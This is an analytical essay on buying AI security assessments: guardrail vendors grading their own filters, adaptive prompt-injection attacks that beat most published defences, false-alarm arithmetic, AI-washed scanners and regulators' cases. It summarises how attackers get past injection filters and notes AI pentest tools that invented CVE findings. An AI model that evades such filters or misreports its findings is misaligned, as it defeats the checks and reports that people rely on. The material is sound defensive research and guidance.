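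### Schulhoff's sales cycle

Schulhoff describes how guardrails reach customers with an example he calls "somewhat speculative". The head of security at a large company hears that prompt injection is a serious problem and calls in an AI security vendor. The vendor runs automated red teaming and shows that the company's models will give bad advice or write hate speech. The alarmed client asks what to do, and the vendor offers a guardrail that it says catches almost every attack. The client signs a large contract. Some of these steps have stronger evidence than others.

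Automated tools find successful attacks against nearly every product, so a vendor that also sells the remedy can count on its test finding at least one.

The findings plausibly alarm clients, and sellers encourage that alarm. F5 tells potential buyers in its listing that AI risks are "growing exponentially". But Schulhoff gives no evidence of how clients react, and some heads of security have presumably seen enough alarming reports from other kinds of vendor to discount these.

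F5, Check Point, Straiker and Lasso advertise AI security assessments and guardrails together. Check Point claims a detection rate above 98% for Lakera, with false alarms below 0.5%. CrowdStrike advertises "up to 99% efficacy" for Pangea, and a footnote attributes the figure to internal benchmark testing. The footnote doesn't define "efficacy" or specify how often the product falls short of 99%.

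There is very little evidence on whether a test leads to a guardrail contract. Schulhoff gives no figures on how many clients buy a guardrail after a test, or how many would have bought one anyway. He reports that people in the industry doubted how well many of these products work and complained to him about misleading evaluations and English-only tests. However, he chose whom to quote, and his own services compete for the same budgets.

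The conflict of interest may affect the choice of remedy more than the number of findings. The 400 forbidden answers can be genuine and still lead the retailer to buy the wrong product. If the retailer's main worry is fraudulent refunds, its contractor can enforce the £100 limit in the payment software without a licence fee. A guardrail company doesn't sell that fix, and its staff may, in good faith, think of filters first.

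### Retesting the prompts that exposed the problem

Once the guardrail is in place, the obvious way for the retailer to test it is to resend the 400 successful prompts. This test is almost certain to show an improvement, even if the guardrail is poor.

One reason is chance. A prompt that worked once may not work again, and the assessor selected these 400 because they had worked. Suppose each succeeds half the time. If the assessor sent them all again with no guardrail, about 200 would succeed. With a guardrail that stops 80% of those, about 40 would succeed, and the vendor could report that successful attacks had fallen by 90%, from 400 to 40. To isolate the guardrail's effect, the assessor has to send the prompts again both with and without it. In this example, that gives 40 successes against 200, and the correct figure of 80%.

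The vendor's familiarity with the test prompts is harder to remove. The vendor has the 400 prompts and can adjust the filter until it blocks them, much as the retailer's contractor could block the January prompts one by one. New prompts from the same red-teaming software help only partly, because the vendor may have trained the filter on that software's output.

The check also doesn't measure how many ordinary customer questions about kettles and late parcels the guardrail would refuse, which the retailer needs to know.

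Schulhoff's main technical objection is that vendors test guardrails on a fixed list of prompts written to attack other models. Such tests do not measure how a guardrail handles adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence. To show the difference, Schulhoff suggests running a vendor's red-teaming software against its own guardrail, and he expects the guardrail to break.

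### What happened when attackers adapted

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this objection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences with methods that used failed attempts to improve later ones. Earlier reports had put attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

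Each defence adds protective instructions to the prompt, trains the model to resist attacks, filters what goes in or comes out, or hides a signal that an attack should disturb. Meta SecAlign's developers, who used training, had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles tasks such as messages and travel bookings. The adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time there. Two defences that add protective instructions let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

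Four of the 12 were filters, the kind of product at the end of Schulhoff's sales cycle. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Guardrail | Tasks the agent completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
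| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

A vendor of PIGuard could have run the fixed attack before and after installation and truthfully reported that attack success fell from 30% to zero. PIGuard still failed in 71% of scenarios against an attacker who adapted, and the agent completed only about half as many tasks as before. Protect AI's filter reduced the agent's usefulness just as much and gave less protection.

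Fixed attacks don't always make a guardrail look better than it is. Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced the success rate of this fixed attack, so a buyer who saw those figures would have had fair warning. With GPT-5 Mini as the model, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without any of the four filters, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no filter and in 49% to 81% with one. Testing that agent with only the fixed attack would have shown neither its weakness nor each filter's effect on it.

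The human part of the study was a contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part in 40 challenges, and together they beat all of them. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attack attempted, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours people, since many of them tried each scenario and the automated attack had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the automated attack, and the other two did worse than it. A retailer whose assessor uses only automated attacks should still expect a crowd of motivated people to find more weaknesses.

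In the contest's Prompt Guard challenges, a larger share of submissions also succeeded with the filter than without it for five of the six models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter probably didn't help the attackers, because people submitted whatever they liked, as often as they liked, and the two groups of submissions were not equally good. A seller's before-and-after figures have the same weakness if different testers, or the same testers with more practice, run the second round.

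Nasr and colleagues were testing whether these defences could fail, so they let their attack software see the filter's verdict and confidence score after each try. Someone attacking the retailer's assistant would usually see only a refusal. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their success rates are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast, although a patient amateur could manage the median of 21 to 46 tries in the table. That median leaves out the scenarios in which the attack never succeeded, so it understates the effort needed against the better filters.

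The researchers also have industry ties. Most worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and Schulhoff was one of the main contributors. Google sells Model Armor, so at least one result was unwelcome to an author's employer.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted text. They expected their attacks to fail against these defences in most of their scenarios, because the injected text would arrive too late to change the plan. Such designs suit only some tasks and make an agent less useful, but a retailer who asks only guardrail companies for advice may never hear about them.

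### Comparisons by people who don't sell the guardrail

Since 2025, several groups have compared guardrails they didn't make. Their results vary so much that a buyer can learn little from a single detection rate, whoever measured it.

The most informative comparison is *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) by Liu, a researcher at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Liu tested 15 prompt-injection filters on three datasets. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted. AgentDojo and τ-bench imitate what an agent's tools return, such as a calendar entry or a product record. To compare the filters fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless inputs in each dataset. The last column uses the filters' normal settings instead.

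| Filter | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard ranked first of the 15 on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. A seller could cite the first result in its marketing and a competitor could cite the second, and both would be quoting an independent study correctly.

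Liu traced PIGuard's first place to the training data its developers had published, which contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None of the attacks in Liu's main test were among those inputs, but the test attacks came from the same generator and were placed in the same kinds of email and table. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks Liu used in τ-bench, though as short prompts instead of text inside a product record. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had been trained on in that form and 55.8% of the others, so it had learned to recognise a format more than a set of attacks.

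If a company sells both red teaming and a guardrail, and trains the guardrail on its own red team's output, the guardrail should do well on new attacks from that red team and may do much worse on anyone else's. Holding back some prompts for the final test would not expose the problem, because those prompts come from the same red team.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses a stricter method, holding back a whole collection of prompts from training and testing on that. It draws on 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts in all. It merges two of them because both came from games with identical instructions for guarding a password, so training on one would have improved scores on the other. According to Liu, scores fell when the classifier was tested on a collection left out of its training.

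Nasr and colleagues found that PIGuard stopped every fixed attack in AgentDojo, while Liu found that it missed nearly every attack there when it was made less sensitive to cut false alarms to 1%. The difference comes mostly from the threshold. At its normal setting, PIGuard caught roughly three quarters of the AgentDojo attacks in Liu's tests, but it also flagged a fifth of the harmless tool outputs, including the message "Password updated."

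False alarm rates were more consistent across benchmarks than detection rates. A filter that often flagged harmless AgentDojo outputs tended to do the same on τ-bench, so a buyer can learn something useful from a cheap test on harmless data. However, a filter's false alarm rate on ordinary prose is a poor guide to its rate on these benchmarks. The second version of Protect AI's filter flagged 1.2% of business emails, 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs.

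The best filter in one setting can be a poor choice in another. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested 11 filters on legal contracts, where a counterparty might hide an instruction to an AI reviewer. Contracts are full of legitimate commands, and two filters flagged every one of 510 public contracts. The Horizon-Labs filter, which led both of Liu's agent tests, flagged 12% of the public contracts and 15% of another 683, though nobody had planted instructions in them. The researchers judged none of the 11 usable for this purpose. Each filter failed to beat a text search for five fixed patterns on at least one measure.

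In one experiment, adding a stock phrase from well-known attacks to single sentences raised their average Prompt Guard 2 score from about 0.04 to 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 triggers an alarm. A test list full of such phrases would make that filter look excellent.

Heimann and colleagues work at Ivo AI, a legal-software company, and their proposed approach performed best in their own test. They gave a general model, Claude Opus 4.8, written instructions for spotting injections. It flagged none of the clean contracts and always scored a contract with a planted attack above the original. The result is impressive, but the same team wrote the attacks, the instructions and the scoring. They have released the test material, so a competitor can check it.

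*Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) shows how the make-up of a test set can determine the result. Its researchers identified 13 products on sale in the summer of 2024 but could test only seven. Several scored well on accuracy. The researchers attribute this largely to their own data, since most of the prompts were malicious, which favours filters that block too readily.

The researchers couldn't test six of the products. Liu's comparison also excludes commercial services that customers reach over the internet, and Heimann and colleagues tested filters whose weights anyone can download. Model Armor is an exception. Outsiders have therefore published much more about free filters than about many of the paid ones whose sellers advertise 98% or 99%.

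### What 99% detection would mean

Suppose a guardrail really does catch 99% of attacks. An attacker can try more than once. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

At 98%, the lower limit of Check Point's claim, it is 87%. One percentage point makes this much difference because it doubles the share of attacks that get through, from 1% to 2%.

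The formula is only a rough guide here, since tries are rarely independent and attackers can learn from refusals. An attacker would need 69 independent tries for an even chance of getting past a filter that catches 99% of them. Nasr and colleagues had to get past both Gemini and the Prompt Guard filter, and they succeeded in 94% of scenarios with a median of 21 tries.

Even after a message gets past the filter, the model may refuse the request or the payment software may reject the refund. The 63% is therefore the chance that a message reaches the model, and the chance of losing money may be far smaller.

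The second difficulty is false alarms. Suppose the retailer's assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests:

| | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 1 | 989,901 |

The guardrail blocks 10,098 requests, and only 99 of them, about 1%, are attacks. Nearly 10,000 customers get a refusal for asking an ordinary question. If an employee spent a minute on each blocked request, finding the real attacks would take 168 hours.

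At the limits of Check Point's figures (98% detection and 0.5% false alarms), about 2% of blocked requests would be attacks. For half of them to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one harmless request in 10,000. A test on 1,000 harmless prompts can't establish a rate that low, because a filter with ten times that rate would still have a better than one-in-three chance of producing no false alarms.

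False alarms are a bigger problem for agents, because a filter may check every document and tool result that an agent reads. If each task involves ten checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter will wrongly stop nearly 10% of tasks, assuming the errors are independent. Liu found that the Protect AI filter that flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

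A vendor's percentages matter less where attacks are common. If half the messages in a channel were attacks, 99% of the blocked messages would be real attacks. A retailer should therefore multiply the vendor's rates by its own traffic before judging them.

### The case for buying both from one company

Companies that sell both assessments and guardrails can reasonably argue that their staff see new attacks every day and can build protection against them quickly. Check Point credits Lakera's detection partly to more than 80 million attack patterns from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a model. Few independent consultants could collect as much. This experience is a good reason to expect an effective guardrail, but it doesn't justify letting the same company grade it, because a test drawn from those patterns would measure the guardrail on attacks it was already built to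 detect.

Another reply is that companies actually run the tests that come with their tools. A separate assessment needs a budget, a contract and someone to arrange it, and a busy team may put it off until after launch. OpenAI makes this case for building Promptfoo into Frontier, where developers could find faults while still writing the agent. It is probably right about convenience. If a team would never commission an independent test, running a conflicted one every week may well catch more faults. But neither OpenAI nor Promptfoo's founders give figures on whether teams test more when the tool is built in.

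Sellers can also argue that an imperfect guardrail can still be worth having. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard raised the median number of tries attackers needed from 13 to 46 and stopped the attacks in 29% of scenarios where the unprotected agent always failed. The researchers call filters "useful—but limited" because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. But Schulhoff, a co-author, concludes that guardrails don't deter attackers, because people in live contests kept going until they got through, even if it took them somewhat longer.

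However, contestants are a poor guide to whether a guardrail would deter ordinary customers. They had set aside time, they broke no law, and the winner got $8,000. Someone seeking a £30 refund may give up after ten refusals. The retailer could also suspend an account after several blocked messages, which would make a filter that takes 46 tries to beat a serious obstacle. With a 1% false alarm rate, though, this would sometimes lock out an honest customer. Even Schulhoff accepts that a guardrail against one narrow behaviour, such as talking about competitors, may have some use.

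An assessor with no remedy to sell can still run a poor test. Liu cites Mozilla.ai, which compared nine open guardrails in 2025 and concluded from BIPIA's emails and tables that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. Liu's audit suggests that the test resembled PIGuard's training data, which would explain the result without any bias on Mozilla.ai's part. An independent assessor who runs a public list of prompts through a guardrail would give the retailer as much false comfort as a biased one, and perhaps more, because the retailer would trust the result.

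### Auditors and rating agencies

Other industries have had similar conflicts for much longer. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from consulting and other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of listed American companies from selling those clients many other services, including the design of their financial information systems.

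Credit rating agencies have a different conflict of interest: the company or bank that issues a bond usually pays for its rating, and it can switch to another agency if it expects a better rating there. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to large numbers of mortgage securities that they later downgraded sharply.

Guardrail sellers that test AI security are only partly comparable to auditors and rating agencies. Andersen had a reason to keep its client happy, and a bond issuer wants a high rating, so the auditor and the rating agency were both under pressure to report good news. A guardrail seller gains from bad results in the first test and good results in the second. In the first test, it is more like a garage that inspects a car and then offers to repair it. The comparison with auditors fits the second test better, because the seller is then reporting on its own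 work to a client whose contract it wants to renew.

The readers also differ, because investors relied on opinions from an auditor or agency they had not hired, while the retailer mostly commissions a security assessment for itself. It would rather hear about a flaw than have it hidden, unless it wants a clean report to show to business customers or an insurer. In that case, it has the same reason as a bond issuer to look for a lenient assessor, and the outsider who relies on the report has no say in the choice.

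A client can also check the failures an AI assessor reports more easily than an investor can check a set of accounts. With the full logs, the retailer's contractor can resend any of the 400 prompts and read the answer. A clean result after the guardrail is installed is much harder to check, because the guardrail may still fail against attacks the assessor didn't try.

The Enron case does not show how often AI assessors distort their results. Schulhoff describes an incentive, and Nasr, Liu, Heimann and their colleagues measured how well defences work, but none of them compared the findings of assessors who sell guardrails with those of assessors who don't. The measurements do show that a seller can produce a flattering figure without dishonesty, by testing its guardrail on attacks similar to its training examples.

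## Ordinary scanners sold as AI security testing

The fourth complaint is about AI-washing, which means exaggerating how much a product or service uses or tests AI. In this market, it can take three forms. Some sellers run an ordinary web or network scan and call it a test of the AI product. Some run a free scanner or a fixed list of prompts against the chat window and call it expert red teaming. Others add a language model to a conventional scanner and sell it as an "AI-powered" or "autonomous" penetration tester. The phrase "AI penetration testing" fits all three because it can mean testing of an AI product or testing by one.

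### The older complaint about scans

Penetration testers were complaining about mislabelled scans long before companies used chatbots. Packt's *Post scanning actions*, a textbook chapter, says that companies selling penetration tests too often just run a scanner and rework its report, without checking by hand that the flaws are real. The client could have downloaded the scanner, and the practice makes it harder for competitors to charge for manual work. Wolf & Company's *Whatever Happened Last Time, It Wasn't a Penetration Test* describes clients who call it cheating when a tester asks for administrator credentials for a vulnerability assessment. The firm takes this as a sign that an earlier seller misled them.

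TrustedSec's *Apples, Pears, and Oranges* recommends comparing a seller's process with PTES, a published standard that divides a penetration test into seven phases. A scan covers part of the fourth, vulnerability analysis. In the next two, the tester exploits a flaw and finds out what it gives access to. A scan of the retailer's website might report that the upload form uses an outdated file reader. A penetration tester would upload a specially made file, try to take over the server, and report which customer records they could reach from there.

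These are practitioners' complaints and don't show how common the problem is, and both companies sell the manual work they recommend. The difference between a scan and a penetration test still matters to a retailer that takes card payments. Security Arsenal's *Penetration testing vs. vulnerability scanning* notes that the payment-card industry's security standard requires a penetration test and, separately, quarterly scans.

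In *Delve*, an anonymous post by someone who says their employer was a client, DeepDelver (2026) accuses the compliance start-up Delve of publishing false security claims for its customers. The author says that Delve's public page about the client listed a penetration test when the client had only had a scan, and that the page was complete before any work began. During negotiations, Delve allegedly cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, which would leave at most $30 an hour for the testing. The author also says that the "AI-native" platform consisted mostly of pre-filled forms, with a chatbot that gave generic advice.

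Delve denies the allegations and, according to Infinity Compliance, says that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the certifications. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the allegations as unproven but warns that if certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

### Six scanners and a deliberately flawed shop

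*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) gives better evidence of what a scan can miss. The researchers built an online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They ordered scans from six commercial services that certify shops for card payments. After each scan, they made only the repairs the service demanded, then had the shop scanned again until it passed.

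| Price per year | Flaws found, of 29 | Repairs needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| $2,190 | 21 | 21 |
| $2,995 and $495 (two services, one scanning system) | 17 | 10 |
| $250 | 16 | 13 |
| $236 | 16 | 9 |
| $804 | 7 | 3 |

Industry rules required the shop to fix 26 of the flaws. All six services certified it while it still accepted login details over an unencrypted connection. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the $250 service found only one flaw fewer than the $2,995 one.

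The scanners did worst on the eight flaws in the shop's own code. Only the best scanner found any of them, and it found two. None found either of the SQL injection flaws in the login pages. The best scanner did report a SQL injection flaw, but in a harmless currency-switching feature, and the researchers had to change working code to get their certificate. The scanners did test the site, sending between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests each. Rahaman and colleagues also tried four general website scanners on the application flaws that the six had missed, and one of the four found one of the two SQL injection flaws.

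The results show that a buyer could conclude little from a pass. SQL injection was also the way into McKinsey's AI platform, so a clean scan of an AI product may be weak evidence even about the ordinary flaws it is supposed to cover. The experiment was small, though, and the scanners are now at least seven years old. It also doesn't show that anyone mislabelled a scan, because the services sold certification, not penetration tests. The researchers withheld the services' names because some sellers' terms forbid customers to publish benchmark results, which may also help explain why such comparisons are scarce.

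### A web scan presented as a test of an AI product

Suppose a firm scans the retailer's servers, certificates and web forms, then delivers an "AI security assessment" with the assistant's name on the cover. The scan may be competent, but the report falsely implies that someone tried to manipulate the assistant.

The retailer can check whether the report would read the same if the assistant were a page of frequently asked questions. If it would, nobody tested the AI. A report on the assistant should contain conversations with it, documents that the testers planted for it to retrieve, and a list of the tool requests they tried to trigger or forge.

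An ordinary scan is still worth having. OWASP treats conventional testing as one of three strategies for testing an AI system. The others are attacking the model and checking that it still performs as intended, which can reveal tampering with the model or its training data. OWASP recommends combining conventional tests with AI red teaming, because the server that connects an agent to its tools may be open to SQL injection. For a retailer that has never scanned its upload form, a correctly labelled scan may well be a better first purchase than 5,000 jailbreak prompts.

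### A free scanner presented as expert red teaming

A seller can instead test the assistant but add almost nothing of its own. It downloads Garak or Promptfoo, runs the standard attacks and puts its logo on the results. Erez and colleagues put the cost of a Garak scan at about $15, so a client who pays thousands is paying for whatever the firm adds. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's buying guide warns about firms that pass off stock jailbreak libraries as their own work.

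Using a free tool isn't a bad sign in itself, because the tools leave much of the work to the operator. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), an operator using PyRIT must know which attacks suit the target and must set up and combine converters, which rewrite a prompt by, for example, translating or encoding it. If an attack fails, the operator has to build another. Someone then has to interpret the records and classify the findings.

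Dheekonda and colleagues work at Dreadnode, which offers an AI agent to take over this work, so they have a reason to stress how hard it is. But FAR.AI's results also suggest that it is hard, since attack combinations chosen by an expert worked far more often against Gemini 3.1 Pro than random ones.

The retailer can check what it paid for by running the free tool itself on default settings and comparing the results with the assessment's findings. Expert work should produce findings that the default run doesn't, such as ones that take several steps, depend on the retailer's own rules and end in a tool call. For example, a tester might use six messages to persuade the assistant that a manager has approved a larger refund, then check whether the payment software pays it.

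Records of the work also help distinguish tailored testing from a standard scan. OWASP wants findings about agents to include the steps for reproducing them and how often those steps worked. Notes on failed attacks are useful evidence of human effort, because a tester who tailored the attacks will have abandoned some ideas. A standard scan also produces failed attacks, but they are the same for every client.

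### "AI-powered" penetration testers

In the remaining practice, vendors claim to use AI to do the testing, and the product under test may be an ordinary website. XBOW's *10 Red Flags to Investigate When Evaluating AI Pentesting Vendors* (2026) acknowledges "a fair amount of 'AI washing'" in XBOW's own market. It says that "AI pentesting" can mean a language model wrapped around a scanner, or agents that adapt to what they find and chain several flaws into one attack. It sorts the products by who is in charge: a person who uses AI to help with tasks, a person who directs AI as it carries out whole phases, or an AI agent that runs the attack from start to finish.

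In the weakest assessments, the AI may only write the report. Nexcur, another seller, describes vulnerability scans whose results a language model has reworded to look like penetration tests. In the reports Nexcur has read, the supposed proof of a flaw was a link to its entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, with no demonstration on the client's system. The severity scores in those reports also didn't match the attacks described.

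XBOW suggests asking for a demonstration of a full test, from the start to the finished report, and for a trial on the buyer's own system. The retailer could also borrow Rahaman's method and plant a few flaws in a copy of its site, including one that an attacker can reach only by exploiting another first. A scanner that matches known patterns would probably miss that one. Two of XBOW's other warning signs, reliance on a single agent and AI added later to an older product, are less persuasive because they may describe its competitors better than they describe bad tests. An established scanner company could add a very good agent.

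Some critics go further and reject the label "penetration testing" for any automated tool. Compass IT Compliance, which sells manual tests, says in *The Penetration Testing Industry Has an Automation Problem* that using the label this way "borders on misleading", because a real test is the work of a skilled professional. But this definition excludes automated tools whatever they can do. The agent that took over McKinsey's platform found a flaw, exploited it and reached the data, which is what clients pay penetration testers to do. By 2026 a claim that AI carries out the attack can be true, and the retailer needs to find out whether it is true of the product on offer.

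A low price doesn't prove that a test is only a scan. Security Arsenal, which sells tests by AI agents under human direction, argues that such tests can be cheap because they need less labour, while a mislabelled scan is cheap because nobody attempts an attack. It advises clients to ask for proof of exploitation either way. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *AI-Augmented Pentesting* makes claims that a client can check. It names XBOW as the supplier of the AI, says which work human testers do, and promises that the AI will confirm every finding with a working exploit.

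Practitioners' experience of these tools is mixed. ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* reports on a survey by Pentest-Tools, which sells testing software. Nine in ten respondents who had used AI to generate findings said that the results needed significant manual validation. Just over six in ten said this of between 5% and 25% of their findings, and 27% said it of more than a quarter. For most respondents, therefore, at least three quarters of findings did not need significant manual validation.

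One respondent spent two days sorting through 300 findings and threw out 250 as duplicates, flaws nobody could exploit, or CVE entries the AI had made up. That is a precision of about 17%, though finding 50 real flaws could still be worth two days' checking. Volume is a separate problem, since only one in five respondents had a process that could handle 500 or more AI-generated candidates from a single engagement, and 30% said that number would be unmanageable.

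Respondents used AI much more for finding flaws (74%) than for exploiting and chaining them (37%). They named business logic as AI's biggest weakness. One said the tools could identify SQL injection but struggled with rules such as limiting a discount coupon to one use per customer. Others described a shop that gave goods away when someone entered a negative quantity, and a web address that exposed another user's data when someone changed the ID in it. The retailer's refund rules are also business logic. The survey pooled opinions about many tools, so it doesn't measure any one tool's accuracy. The tools are also improving quickly.

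### What each would find in the support assistant

The table shows the expected, not measured, results of using these services on the retailer's assistant and the website around it. A conventional scanner finds the same flaws whether or not its seller calls it AI-powered, so both versions share a column. The last column describes a test of the whole product by people, capable AI agents or both.

| Flaw | Conventional scan, with or without an AI label | Free scanner on default settings | Skilled test of the whole product |
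|---|---|---|---|
| The upload form uses an outdated file reader | Finds it if the version is visible | Misses it | Should find and exploit it |
| The login form allows SQL injection | May find it | Misses it | Should find and exploit it |
| Changing an ID in a web address shows another customer's order | Usually misses it | Misses it | Should find it |
| The assistant will write a keylogger | Misses it | Probably finds it | Should find it and rate the harm |
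| The assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a complaint | Misses it | Misses it unless someone plants the document | Should find it |
| The £100 refund limit exists only in the system prompt | Misses it | May record a promise of a larger refund, but not whether the money moves | Should find it |

The retailer could sensibly buy the conventional scan and run the free scanner itself. Together they might find three of the six flaws at little cost. But if either is misleadingly labelled, the retailer may believe that someone has also checked the refund limit and the complaints.

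### Regulators' cases

Regulators can already act against false claims of this kind under general laws on deception. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) launched Operation AI Comply in September 2024 with five cases. According to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026), the agency began more than a dozen further AI-washing cases in 2025. Many of the recent cases concerned claims made to other businesses. The FTC requires the same evidence for these claims as for claims made to consumers, so an assessor couldn't excuse a false brochure by saying that the customer should have known better.

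The nearest parallel to an ordinary scan with an AI label is the FTC's case against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms. They sold small businesses an "AI-powered" service that supposedly listened to conversations through smart devices and chose local advertisements based on them. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the companies resold email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The three agreed to pay $930,000, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August.

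The two smaller firms also faced a charge of giving Cox the means to deceive its customers, through marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. A toolmaker that gives consultancies false descriptions of its scanner might face a similar charge.

Evolv, the subject of a November 2024 FTC case, sold AI weapons scanners to schools and said they would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless objects. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that someone later used to stab a student, and flagged laptops and water bottles. After the stabbing, school officials raised the scanners' sensitivity, which produced a 50% false alarm rate. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts and barred Evolv from misrepresenting its products' accuracy, their use of AI, or the results of any testing. A similar order against a guardrail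 seller would apply to most of the figures in its advertising.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which it accused of advertising AI capabilities they didn't have, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. SC Media's *What is AI washing* reports penalties of $225,000 and $175,000. Not every case against an AI company is about AI-washing. The allegations in the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) concern projected revenue, valuation and customer demand. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* reports that the agency's enforcement chief said in October 2026 that it was reviewing AI companies' disclosures to investors, so more cases may follow.

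Enforcement has been uneven. The FTC set aside its order against the AI writing service Rytr in December 2025. The largest judgments listed by Everything-PR (2026) involved promises about earnings, not product performance. One of them, against Air AI, was for $18 million, but CFO Dive reports that the operators couldn't pay and the settlement requires only $50,000 from them. The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own review body, has objected to demonstrations that exaggerate what an AI product can consistently do, but its decisions aren't legally binding.

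None of these cases concerned an AI security assessment, and Fleischaker's survey, which runs to August 2026, doesn't mention one that did. A case based only on the label "AI red teaming" might be hard to bring. The FTC could show that Cox's service used no voice data, but sellers and standards bodies don't agree on what "AI red teaming" includes, so a firm that ran a stock list of prompts could argue that it had delivered what it advertised. A specific claim, such as "our testers attacked every tool the assistant can use", would be much easier to check against the logs.

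## How buyers and practitioners judge an assessment

If an assessor tests the retailer's support assistant and finds nothing serious, the assistant may be secure or the test may have been weak, and the report would look the same either way. tl;dr sec's *Buying Security* (2022), a guide to buying security tests, reports that the software-security expert Gary McGraw called such tests a "badness-o-meter" in 2007, because their results range from "your security sucks" to "we don't know" and can't show that a system is secure.

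How much a clean report should reassure the retailer depends on the assessor. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assistant has a serious flaw, which a thorough assessor would find 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. A clean report lowers the chance of a flaw to 17% if the assessor is thorough, but only to 44% if the assessor is weak. If the retailer thinks it is equally likely to have hired either kind, the chance falls to 33%. Because weak assessors deliver clean reports more often, the retailer should also raise its estimate of the chance that it hired a weak one from 50% to 60%.

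AI products add to the difficulty because the same prompt can produce different answers. A tester who tries a working attack once may get a refusal and move on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. The results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they run.

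### The market for lemons

George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that a market can collapse when buyers can't judge the quality of what they're buying, even if every possible sale would benefit both sides. His example is used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. In his model, car quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale.

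At any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality of the cars for sale is p/2. The average car is then worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price, so nobody buys a car.

A similar calculation works for AI security assessments. Suppose a thorough test costs the assessor £20,000 and is worth £30,000 to the retailer, while a scan costs £1,000 and is worth £2,000. Both kinds of seller call their service AI red teaming. If half the sellers are thorough, an assessment is worth £16,000 on average, which doesn't cover the cost of a thorough test. The thorough firms leave, and the retailer should then pay no more than £2,000. Thorough firms can survive only if they make up at least 64% of sellers. Even then, each could save £19,000 by selling a scan at the same price.

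The security researcher Haroon Meer applied Akerlof's idea to penetration testing in 2012, according to tl;dr sec. The idea's central assumption, that buyers can't see quality, fits AI security assessments well, but three others fit less well.

The used cars in Akerlof's model all sell at one price, whereas AI security services range from free to more than £50,000 a year. These price differences help buyers only if more expensive services are better, and price was a poor guide to quality among the payment-card scanners that Rahaman and colleagues tested.

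Car owners also know what they are selling. An assessor knows how hard its staff worked, but not how many flaws they missed.

Finally, unlike a car's quality, which is set before the car goes on sale, an assessment's quality can depend on how hard the assessor decides to work for that client. The same firm can therefore do a better test for a client who is likely to check the work.

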